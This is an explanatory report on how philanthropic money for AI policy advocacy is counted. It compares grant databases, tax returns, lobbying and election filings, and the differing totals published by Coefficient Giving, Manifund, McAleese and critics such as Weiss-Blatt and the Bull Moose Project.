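# Estimating how much philanthropic money flows into AI policy advocacy

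## What is being counted, and which records show it?

Philanthropic funding of AI policy advocacy is charitable money that pays for attempts to change what governments do about artificial intelligence. In the United States, where most of the money and most of the records are, it supports think tanks, university centres, fellowships in government offices, public campaigns and some registered lobbyists. The largest funder concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given to all its causes came from the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The funding has itself become a political subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported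 that David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI.

Published figures differ by a factor of more than 100,000. At the low end, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), a Washington group that lobbies for AI rules, reported spending $230,000 on lobbying in one quarter. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* forecasts over $1 billion of AI commitments in 2026. A "map" of the movement's funding totals $2.879 billion. The largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group.

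These figures could all be accurate, because they measure different things. The $230,000 is what one organisation spent on one activity in three months. The $1 billion is what one funder expects to promise in a year, much of it for laboratory-style research. The $43 billion is the total of gifts already made and gifts that rich people have said they will make, for causes well beyond AI.

### Advocacy, lobbying and the bodies that do them

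Advocacy is work meant to change what governments do about AI, such as a campaign of online videos or a private briefing for a Senate aide. Lobbying is narrower. US tax and disclosure laws define it as contact with officials, or an appeal to the public, about specific legislation, but the details differ between the laws. The tax rules for charities count work on state bills and advertisements urging voters to call their senator about a bill. Federal disclosure law covers neither, but it does cover talks with senior executive-branch officials about regulations, which the charity rules leave out. A think-tank paper on how to license large AI models may not count as lobbying under either law.

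An organisation's tax status determines how much lobbying it may do. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may not take part in elections and may lobby only within limits. For charities that opt into the tax code's fixed formula, that limit rises with the budget, up to $1 million a year. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work. Its donors get no deduction, and the public mostly does not learn who they are. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates, and it must name its donors.

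Estimates need to distinguish between commitments, payments and spending. A commitment is money that a funder has promised, often for several years. A payment is money that has left the funder's account. Spending is what the recipient does with it. Coefficient Giving uses "committed" in two senses. The $351 million it reports having committed to AI work in 2025 is money it promised to grantees. *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, which Coefficient Giving wrote for those grantees, uses "formally committed" for money that the grantee has spent or has signed an agreement to spend, which can happen months or years after the funder's promise.

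### The path of a dollar

Bridgespan (2024), a nonprofit consultancy, describes a donor-advised fund as an account at a public charity to which a donor contributes, taking the tax deduction immediately and prompting the charity to make grants from the account over time. When a donor moves shares into such a fund, the money is legally charitable, but no AI organisation has received any of it yet.

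Next, staff at a grantmaker investigate an organisation and recommend a grant, which a different body may pay. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who choose grants work for a limited liability company that makes none. The money comes from a 501(c)(3) public charity, a 501(c)(4) named the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, the Good Ventures Foundation, or donor-advised funds that Coefficient Giving keeps at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust. Those outside institutions formally make the final decision, but more than 99% of recommended grants have gone through.

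The recipient may be a regranter, meaning another grantmaker that passes the gift on. The money eventually reaches a charity or a 501(c)(4), which spends it on researchers' salaries, printing reports, advertisements or lobbyists' fees.

The total depends heavily on where along this path somebody counts the money. Suppose that in March 2026 a grantmaker promises $1 million over two years to a regranter and pays half immediately. In June the regranter passes $450,000 to a charity. By the end of December the charity has spent $300,000, including $30,000 on lobbying.

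| Point on the path | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grantmaker's commitments | $1,000,000 |
| Grantmaker's payments | $500,000 |
| Charity's receipts | $450,000 |
| Charity's spending | $300,000 |
| Charity's lobbying | $30,000 |

Every line is correct, but a researcher who adds the grantmaker's listed commitments to the regranter's listed payments gets $1.45 million, nearly three times what the grantmaker has paid out.

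The grantmaker's two lines are funder-side counts, which add up what donors report giving. The charity's three lines are recipient-side counts, which add up what organisations received or spent. The distinction is seldom this clear in practice, because recipients also announce money they have only been promised. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) gives a recipient's figure, but it totals the commitments this AI safety research group secured in 2025, not cash received. Its backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Coefficient has been a major funder of the Georgetown centre, so some of the same money may well appear in both funders' lists and again in FAR.AI's announcement.

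### Funders' grant databases

A funder's own grant database is usually the quickest place to find out whom it funds. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the organisation publishes entries for the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. Each of its funds has a separate database, and some entries group similar grants. From 2012 to mid-2025 the organisation also produced a page for most grants with a short summary of the grantee's work. It no longer does, so there is less information for separating advocacy from research among recent grants, which are much larger, than among older ones.

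The missing entries are unlikely to be a random sample. Open Philanthropy's earlier policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gave safety, privacy and impact as reasons for withholding a grant. Under impact, it said that some grantees work on contentious political issues and that publicity could help their opponents prepare. The current policy mentions rare cases in which publication would make a grantee's work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings. A grant to press for a disputed AI bill fits that description far better than a grant to study how neural networks work internally. The databases therefore probably understate advocacy by more than they understate AI safety work as a whole, but without a total for the withheld grants, an outsider cannot tell whether the gap is trivial.

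Regranters also publish lists of their grants. EA Funds is a group of pooled funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct giving by evidence and calculation. *EA Funds has a public grants database* lists the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the amount paid out for its public grants. Because these amounts are payouts, they can't be neatly added to another funder's commitments, even when no dollar appears in both lists.

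Grants can also be hard to trace because records may not list the recipient under the name it uses publicly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, appears in grant records under its legal name, Lincoln Network, Inc. A new project without tax-exempt status may receive money through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds funds for it. In that case, searching tax records for the project's name will find nothing.

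### Tax returns

Form 990 is the annual return that most sizeable US nonprofits must file and make public. It gives total revenue, total expenses and the pay of senior staff. Charities that lobby report the amount they spend on it in an attached schedule. Organisations that make grants use another schedule to list each domestic organisation that received more than $5,000, with the amount and a brief description of the purpose. Private foundations file a different version, Form 990-PF, which is the only one of these records that routinely lists each grant paid during the year separately from those approved for later payment.

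This would be nearly enough for a foundation with a single bank account, but it often isn't for funders with more complex arrangements, such as Coefficient. Siviq's *Cari Tuna*, an index of the returns that list Tuna as an officer or director, has separate entries for the Good Ventures Foundation, the Action Fund, Coefficient Giving Advisors and Coefficient's research arm. None of these returns contains the grants that Coefficient recommends from its donor-advised funds. Those grants appear on the return of the institution that houses the account, which lists them with its other donors' grants and doesn't show which account each grant came from. A researcher who reads only the Good Ventures return also misses the money that other donors give on Coefficient's advice, which Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts at over $200 million in 2025, more than double the year before.

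Recipients' returns do not fill the gap, because the public copies of returns from charities and 501(c)(4)s omit contributors' names. A charity's return can also make one donor's money look like broad public support. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that a grant from one of its donor-advised funds counts towards the public support test that a charity must pass, while a grant from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Action Fund does not.

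A limited liability company (LLC) leaves a larger gap in the public record, because it is an ordinary business form and a donor who gives through one files no public list of gifts. The gift becomes public only if the donor or recipient announces it, or if some other law requires disclosure. Rich donors commonly combine the forms. Teaching slides from UT Law CLE, a legal-education programme at the University of Texas, show that one such donor group, Builders Vision, has an LLC, a donor-advised fund and a foundation. The slides list privacy versus disclosure, tax and administrative burden among the factors to weigh when choosing among them.

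Tax returns also become available late. A return is due four and a half months after the end of the organisation's financial year, and a routine extension adds six more. *最安全的AI公司，也守不住安全承诺* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about AI companies' safety promises, reports that OpenAI's nonprofit return for 2024 came out in November 2025. In August 2026 the newest returns in Siviq's list for Tuna were still for 2024. On the usual timetable, the returns for 2026, the year of Coefficient's forecast of $1 billion, can arrive as late as November 2027. Anyone writing about the current boom in AI giving therefore has to rely on what funders announce.

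### Lobbying reports

Federal lobbying reports are available much sooner. Organisations with lobbyists on staff and firms that lobby for clients must file within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report behind the $230,000 figure covers July to September 2024, and Americans for Responsible Innovation posted it on 17 October. It names two lobbyists and their former government posts, lists the House and the Senate as the bodies they contacted, and describes AI-related lobbying under the headings of the computer industry, science and technology, and the federal budget. It gives a single total, not divided among the headings, and does not identify the organisation's funders.

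The group also hires outside lobbying firms, whose fees can be counted twice. Each firm registers separately for each client, as Neil Hill Global Strategies did for this group, and reports what the client paid. An organisation with its own lobbyists also includes those fees in its own total. Legis1, a political data service, puts the group's lobbying spending at $2.81 million since April 2024 and lists payments of $600,000, $240,000 and $140,000 to three firms. If the $2.81 million comes from the group's own reports, it already includes the $980,000 paid to the three firms.

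Reported lobbying totals are also hard to compare between organisations because the law lets some filers use tax definitions of lobbying instead of the disclosure law's own. Each report has a code showing which method the filer used. Americans for Responsible Innovation used the disclosure law's definition. A charity using the tax method would include its appeals to the public and its state lobbying, so two groups with identical activities could report different amounts.

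Much advocacy never appears in these reports. Staff who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for an employer need not register, and research and public education count only if they support a lobbying contact. State lobbying is disclosed separately, under each state's own definitions and deadlines. Leaving it out matters more now that AI legislation has moved to the states, 38 of which enacted AI laws in 2025 by Legis1's count. Some researchers don't use the reported dollar amounts. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, for instance, counts the people whose filings mention data centers, and finds that they rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025.

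### Election filings

Super PACs and other federal political committees report to the Federal Election Commission. Their filings list donors' names and the amounts they gave, which the lobbying reports do not. The filings are also frequent. ARI PAC (2026), the political committee of Americans for Responsible Innovation, filed a report covering only 14 May to 3 June 2026, which shows $20,000 of contributions in those three weeks and $162,500 for the year to date.

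Disclosure stops, though, when money passes through a 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported in April 2026 on Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and transparency and has ties to three super PACs. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of its leaders, said it had more than $50 million in cash. Its only disclosed donor was the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million. On those figures, the source of at least $30 million was not public, and election law did not require the group to reveal it. If such a group gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing will name the group but not its donors.

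Adding up every committee's receipts overstates the total, because money transferred between allied committees is counted twice. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers want light regulation of AI, raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. It sent $13 million on to affiliates, including $3 million to a state-level committee in Florida. On the other side, Axios found that Public First PAC sent just over $1 million to two sister committees.

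As an election approaches, committees must report independent spending on a race within a day or two, but they can wait until the next periodic report to disclose their donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes an example from October. Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports data centers, had reported no donations up to the 30 September cut-off but had just spent $400,000 on a race in South Carolina. Hashim and Irwin inferred that it had raised money after the cut-off, but the filings did not yet show who the donors were.

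### The five choices behind a total

No single record shows a dollar's full path from donor to final use, so anyone publishing an estimate must decide which organisations and activities to include, what share of each grant to count, which years to cover, and whether to count money when it is promised, paid or spent. Many estimates don't disclose all of these choices.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff define their subject as the actors and organisations that seek to reduce extreme AI risks "through and with private philanthropy". They distinguish it from the AI ethics movement, whose main concerns are bias, transparency and power, but acknowledge that the two share many goals and that broad descriptions of either will not fit many of its members. A count using this definition would exclude an ethics group that lobbies Congress and include a mathematician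 who does no advocacy. The Bull Moose Project sets a much wider boundary that includes the Tides Foundation and Arabella Advisors, which serve donors with many causes.

Listing the organisations that receive money does not show how much of it pays for advocacy. Coefficient Giving's portfolio for 2026 includes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems behave as intended. That grant is about a sixth of the $1 billion forecast. Coefficient describes the portfolio as technical safety, security and field-building (grants to train and support people for the field). This description does not mention policy, so it is hard to tell whether, or how far, the total includes policy grants. Investments raise a similar problem, because an investor who hopes to get the money back has not made a gift. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and another large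 donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted.

When an organisation does both research and advocacy, anyone estimating advocacy funding has to decide how much of a grant to assign to each. The terms of a general support grant don't help, because the recipient may spend the money on any of its activities. In the invented example above, the charity devoted a tenth of its spending to lobbying. Its $450,000 could be counted as advocacy money in full, as $45,000, or as an amount in between that includes reports and briefings outside the legal definition of lobbying.

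The choice of period can matter as much as any of this. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a tally of 2026 commitments that closed in July would miss that money. A running total also isn't comparable to an annual one. Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $230,000 on lobbying in one quarter and $2.81 million over about two years.

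Multi-year grants raise the last choice, which is whether to count money when it is promised, paid or spent. Coefficient's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI. A count of commitments would put the whole sum in 2026, while a count of payments would put under $23 million in each year if the instalments were equal. Epoch's actual spending will depend on its hiring. The gap between promise and payment is larger for personal pledges. The Bull Moose Project's total includes $37.8 billion that it lists as publicly committed and $5.9 billion already deployed. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The dollar value of that pledge will change with the share price until they sell or give away the shares.

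## What have funders and their supporters counted?

The earliest totals came from people inside the AI safety movement who wanted to know how large their field was. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, put AI safety spending at about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), estimated $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

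Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, written in 2023 and updated in January 2025, was more systematic. McAleese added up each year's AI safety grants in the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and several smaller funds. By this count, Open Philanthropy had given about $2.8 billion to all causes, of which about $336 million, or 12%, went to AI safety. The median AI safety grant was $257,000 and the average was $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants made up much of the total.

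McAleese defined AI safety as research on reducing severe risks from advanced AI, and left out work on privacy, fairness, jobs and disinformation. But McAleese's examples of Survival and Flourishing Fund grants for 2023 include both $325,000 for a team that tests AI models and $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI. A total built from such grant lists includes some advocacy, which McAleese did not count separately.

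The overview's figures also depend heavily on small accounting decisions. McAleese counted each grant in the year the funder made it, so an $11 million, five-year grant to one university centre made giving in 2021 look unusually high. To avoid counting money twice, McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, a regranter that got about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. The chart left out a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021, which was nearly twice Open Philanthropy's entire AI safety total. The institute campaigns for AI rules as well as making grants, so the omission matters more for estimates of advocacy funding than for estimates of research funding.

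### Coefficient Giving's own series

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since published its own yearly totals. The right-hand column below shows the figures it released in September 2026, which cover "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". The figures for technical safety alone come from the annual letter it published in March.

| Year | Technical AI safety only | Technical safety, security and field-building |
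|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | no figure | over $1 billion (forecast) |

The wider total doubled in 2025 and is forecast to nearly triple in 2026. Technical safety made up 27% of it in 2024 and 45% in 2025, so in both years more than half the money went to security, field-building or something not named in the label.

A few very large grants make up much of the 2026 figure. August's $352 million is about a third of the year's forecast. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from this year, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory. The forecast is recent. The March letter said AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might prefer to spend their time creating organisations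 that could use more money later. About two months later, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the AI governance and policy team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that it expected to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year.

### Are policy grants inside the total?

The total seems to exclude policy grants, because the label doesn't mention them and Coefficient has long had a separate team for AI governance and policy.

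Other evidence points the other way. Coefficient's staff have used the $1 billion figure for three different sets of grants. Muehlhauser used it for all AI grants funded by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, not counting money from dozens of other donors. A recruitment page from Coefficient Giving uses it for AI and biosecurity together, explicitly including AI governance and policy. The September announcement uses it for technical safety, security and field-building, and counts biosecurity separately at more than $150 million so far. If the recruitment page's scope is correct, all AI work, including policy, would get at most about $850 million. If the September announcement's scope is correct and excludes policy, the AI total is well above $1 billion. All three could also be loose descriptions of one growing budget, in which case "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding"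 may be shorthand for everything the AI teams do.

The examples in the announcement don't resolve this. One is the $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, which Muehlhauser helped to recommend, so the portfolio probably includes at least some grants from the governance side. But a funder could reasonably classify Epoch's data collection as field-building. The announcement also welcomes Caleb Watney, who now leads AI policy work in Washington and, according to Coefficient Giving, has taken over the US policy portfolio from Muehlhauser's team. If Coefficient calculates its totals by team, this change could have removed US policy grants from the 2026 figure even if the 2025 figure included them.

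Coefficient's public grant lists also don't settle whether the $351 million includes policy grants. The list for its Navigating Transformative AI fund, which covers governance and policy as well as technical work, shows $324.3 million for 2025, and the list for its GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities fund shows $85.0 million. If $100 million of the grants on the two lists were for governance and policy, excluding them would leave $309 million, and Coefficient would need about $42 million in unpublished grants to reach $351 million. That is quite possible, since it withholds some grants and publishes others late. But the lists are equally consistent with a $351 million total that includes every policy grant and leaves out some of the second fund's work on other risks.

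Nobody outside Coefficient can tell from public evidence whether its series includes policy grants, so anyone who cites the $1 billion as money for AI policy is making an assumption about what the series covers.

### The funder bulletin

The most detailed count by supporters is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people looking for grants or jobs in grantmaking. Manifund is a platform on which donors fund projects in public, and the bulletin's table includes Manifund itself. The compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The first edition came out in the summer and also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its rows for 2025 add up to about $550 million. In the 1 November edition, the rows add up to $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026.

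| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Two public grant lists; Muehlhauser's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from $130M of grants in preparation and a $1B goal across several programmes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A staff member's post; a target on a hiring page since removed |
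| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | none given | $100M | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | An estimate; private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An announcement; an estimate |
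| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Running totals, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | none given | about $10M | A pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Its own data, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | EA Funds' database; its predecessor's remaining money |

Coefficient makes up 72% of the 2025 column, so an error in its row can outweigh errors in most of the others combined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's row is among the better documented because the fund publishes a list of recommended grants. Those recommendations can change, though. The fund cut its 2026 total by about $1.4 million within weeks of publishing it and withdrew one grant after the announcement. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced just over $10 million for 27 projects in early 2025. The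 $20 million figure is a guess because the foundation has not named the winners of its three 2026 calls for proposals.

The 2026 column mixes several kinds of promise. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, had "mobilized" over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, said it would give up to $100 million across all its focus areas, which include animal welfare. The bulletin is supposed to count only AI safety, so Macroscopic's row is probably too high. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Its goal of $1 billion in a year covers several programmes and counts signed grant agreements. It had paid out nearly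 $200 million across all those programmes by late September.

An estimate can also change substantially when giving does not. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves their money mostly by recommending grants. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. In the first edition, the bulletin's compiler doubled that increase to get about $350 million for the year. The November edition instead uses Longview's stated aim of $200 million, which lowers the 2026 total by $150 million.

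The data in the smaller rows are even more uneven. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool that makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps, publishes no yearly figures. The investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million through the GTR fund over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. BlueDot Impact, which runs training courses in AI safety, gave away under $10,000 in 2025 and over $9 million in the first ten months of 2026. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, and none of the new fund's grants were public by November. The $1.2 million for 2025 is from the older fund. EA Funds' grants database omits about 123 of the older fund's grants over its lifetime, worth $4.9 million, but matches the organisation's payout chart for 2025.

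### How much of the bulletin is double counting?

The compiler warns that some money may appear in two rows but says this shouldn't change the overall picture much. That looks right for 2025. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75 million through Manifund's platform, which is 0.3% of the column's total. Coefficient also promised BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, but BlueDot's row for 2025 is zero, so the money appears only once.

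There is more overlap in 2026. Coefficient could have supplied all of BlueDot's $11 million. The Tactical Opportunities Fund had sent another $2.8 million through Manifund by November. About $2 million left over from the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors share a panel of evaluators. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and was expected to put about $5 million into Lightcone's round. Those gifts would also overlap if Coefficient included them in its own total. Counting all of this as duplication removes about $50 million, or under 3%.

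This test catches only overlaps that the funders have disclosed. Coefficient says it advises dozens of other AI safety donors, and Longview also advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. If both organisations advised the same donor on the same grant, each might count it, and no one could tell from the public lists.

Omissions could matter more. Manifund leaves several funders out of the table, including the chipmaker Nvidia, which in October promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The table also omits the Future of Life Institute, which listed eight grants for 2025 worth $7.08 million in total. Adding them would hardly change the column, but a count of grants will miss whatever the institute spends on its own campaigns, which is the spending a tally of advocacy most needs to include.

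### Why the bulletin has $409 million for Coefficient and the funder has $351 million

The bulletin's first edition put Coefficient's 2025 AI safety donations at $400 million. The November edition gives $409 million, the sum of the two public lists. Coefficient's own figure is $58 million lower.

Unpublished grants and late publication can't explain this, because they would make the public lists too small, and here the lists give the larger total. Some grants do go unpublished or appear late. Coefficient's technical team reported making more than 200 grants in 2025, while the list for the whole Navigating Transformative AI fund, including governance, had only 189 entries in October 2026. Some entries cover several grants, but some grants are probably missing too. The lists are far behind for 2026. Together they showed $287 million for the year, less than Coefficient committed in August alone.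 Manifund could not find the $160 million grant to Resolution, the Redwood grant or a $10 million grant for a mathematics institute in either list.

A difference in scope better explains the gap. The GCR Opportunities fund covers global catastrophic risks in general, and some of its grants may have little to do with AI. But excluding the whole fund leaves $324 million, which is $27 million below Coefficient's total. Coefficient must be counting some of the fund's grants, some grants it hasn't published, or both. It may also be leaving out policy grants that the bulletin includes.

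Dates account for part of the difference. In the two weeks to 1 October, the 2025 total for GCR Opportunities fell by $12 million, from $97.0 million to $85.0 million. This drop equals a fifth of the difference and apparently happened because Coefficient moved grants to another year or fund.

If both totals value each grant in the same way, the $58 million difference between them is the minimum value of the publicly listed grants that Coefficient leaves out of its $351 million or assigns to a different year. Any unpublished grants in the $351 million would make that amount larger.

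### Why the figures for 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million

The gap for 2024 runs in the opposite direction. The total that Coefficient published in September 2026 is $168 million, far above the earlier figures. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count from October 2024, found $28 million. Open Philanthropy's own *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* gave roughly $50 million in February 2025, and the letter of March 2026 revised that to $46 million.

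The $28 million estimate came from a few hours' work with the public database. The analyst downloaded every grant in the category "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", labelled each as policy or non-policy, and sorted the non-policy grants by type of research. The analyst based most labels on the grant's name alone and acknowledges errors in the write-up. About 68% of the $28 million was for tests and benchmarks of AI models.

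The $28 million count is lower than the later figures of $46 million and $50 million mostly because it missed the last months of the year and any earlier grants not yet public. An incomplete year can also distort a trend. The analyst projected $10.8 million in technical grants other than evaluations for 2024, down 83% from 2022. Open Philanthropy later said that about $25 million of its technical spending had gone to benchmarks for AI agents, which would leave $21 million to $25 million for everything else. The categories may not match exactly, but on those numbers the fall was closer to 60% or 65%.

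The remaining gap, between roughly $50 million and $168 million, exists mainly because the two figures cover different things. The lower figure covers only technical research projects, which were one part of Coefficient's AI safety giving for 2024. That year a different team paid for training programmes, career advice and events, and the organisation also made grants for information security, such as protecting AI models from theft. A total that includes these grants should be much higher.

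Money from other donors probably explains only a small part of the $122 million gap between the technical figure and the total. Open Philanthropy's public database generally omitted grants that the organization had advised other donors to make, so a count based on the database would miss them. In 2024 those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed for all causes. If their share for AI was similar, they supplied about $25 million of the $168 million total, or a fifth of the gap. Their share for AI could have been higher, but it would need to be several times the average to account for the whole gap.

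### Can a larger database separate out advocacy?

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a searchable database that tries to list all AI safety grants. By 1 November it included more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, going back to 2007 and totalling $3.5 billion. Manifund (2026) draws on funders' lists, tax returns and recipients' announcements, which should catch grants that any one kind of record would miss. But the compilers must recognise when records with different names or dates describe the same grant.

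Trace labels each grant with a cause area, which makes it the most promising of these tallies for identifying policy money. But AI does most of the labelling, and Manifund warns that the labels may be inaccurate. Some amounts are guesses, for funders that don't report their giving. Trace lists $47 million in total for the Tactical Opportunities Fund but can match only 9% of it to individual grants, so nobody can sort the other 91% into research and advocacy.

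A cause label also describes a grant's subject, not whether the grant pays for advocacy. The AI governance label might cover both a historical study of arms control and a campaign to pass a bill. The analyst who sorted Open Philanthropy's grants in 2024 used a simple policy label to remove those grants and study the rest.

Coefficient Giving's job advertisements come closest to giving a figure for policy. In October 2025, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy* said that the eleven-person governance team aimed to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year "over the coming years". Coefficient was hiring advisers for "U.S. AI policy engagement and advocacy work", and expected those who made grants to direct $10 million to $30 million each in their first year. In a later advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient expects each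 grantmaker on Watney's new team to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more.

These figures indicate the scale, but they are recruiters' hopes, and Coefficient has published no matching record of what the teams gave. A US policy team with five such grantmakers would give at least $50 million to $100 million a year, which is substantial compared with the $351 million for 2025 but far less than the $1 billion Coefficient forecasts for 2026.

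Even an exact total of the governance team's grants would overstate spending on advocacy. In 2024 the grants paid for work on national policy, but also for international coordination, companies' self-regulation, training, strategic analysis and tracking AI trends. The total would include the team's funding for Epoch AI, which charts computing power, along with any money spent on briefing senators.

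## What have critics counted, and do their totals hold up?

Critics of AI safety philanthropy began with the same public grant records as its supporters, and their early totals were similar to the supporters' totals. The best-known count is by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. Her total was about $500 million in December 2023, passed $1 billion when she added one very large gift, and reached $2.879 billion in October 2026. The Bull Moose Project's total is $43 billion, most of which is the estimated value of shares that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away.

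### The first $500 million

Weiss-Blatt published her first total in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. The total covers grants since 2014 from effective altruist funders, mainly Open Philanthropy. The others were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. She used the funders' websites and two collections of donation records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. She left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation.

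The $500 million total is believable as a measure of AI safety funding. Stephen McAleese's overview found about $336 million from Open Philanthropy alone, which would be two-thirds of that total. But the two counts aren't independent. Both rely heavily on Open Philanthropy's database of published grants and exclude nearly the same subjects, so any grant missing from the database would lower both.

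The total may also be a little too high. It counts some money twice unless Weiss-Blatt subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, as McAleese did. FTX collapsed in November 2022. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that charities had relied on grants the Future Fund promised, and that the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of other grants. A list of the Future Fund's announced grants therefore includes money that recipients never got or had to return.

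Whether this matters depends on how people use the $500 million figure. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to it by saying that the same money could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria. His argument needs only a fair total of what effective altruists gave to AI work, which Weiss-Blatt had. But she uses the figure in her own article to explain campaigners' influence, introducing it straight after describing their appearances before the US Senate and the House of Lords. By her definition, the money paid for "reducing risks from advanced AI", which includes a great deal of mathematics and machine learning research. Her explanation needs an estimate of how much went to the people lobbying legislators, and she did not make one.

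### Counting the $665 million gift

Weiss-Blatt's first tally, $500 million, omitted a gift larger than everything it counted. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an entry in InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's online guide to advocacy groups. Weiss-Blatt later corrected the omission in a post on X, which the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* preserves. She wrote that her $500 million summary and a second one of $883 million had both left out the gift, and that the true figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. She rounded this to "over $1 Billion".

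She was right that a count of money entering the field should include the gift. Deciding what value to give it is harder, because the institute's accounts suggest that most of the gift has not paid for anything its critics object to.

Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, covers 2022 and 2023:

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor contributions received | $21,898 | $4,874,714 |
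| Grants to charitable organisations | $372,709,520 | $9,856,990 |
| Program services | $5,143,597 | $5,441,577 |
| Net assets at year end | $11,577,504 | $1,207,675 |

The institute paid out $372.7 million in grants in 2022 and just under $10 million the year after. By the end of 2022 it had under $12 million left. The 2022 total looks much more like the transfer of an endowment to other organizations than ordinary grantmaking, though the statement of activities does not list recipients. The other $293 million or so of the gift's headline value does not appear in these two years. Some of it may never have been obtainable in dollars, since a gift of cryptocurrency is worth only what the recipient can sell it for.

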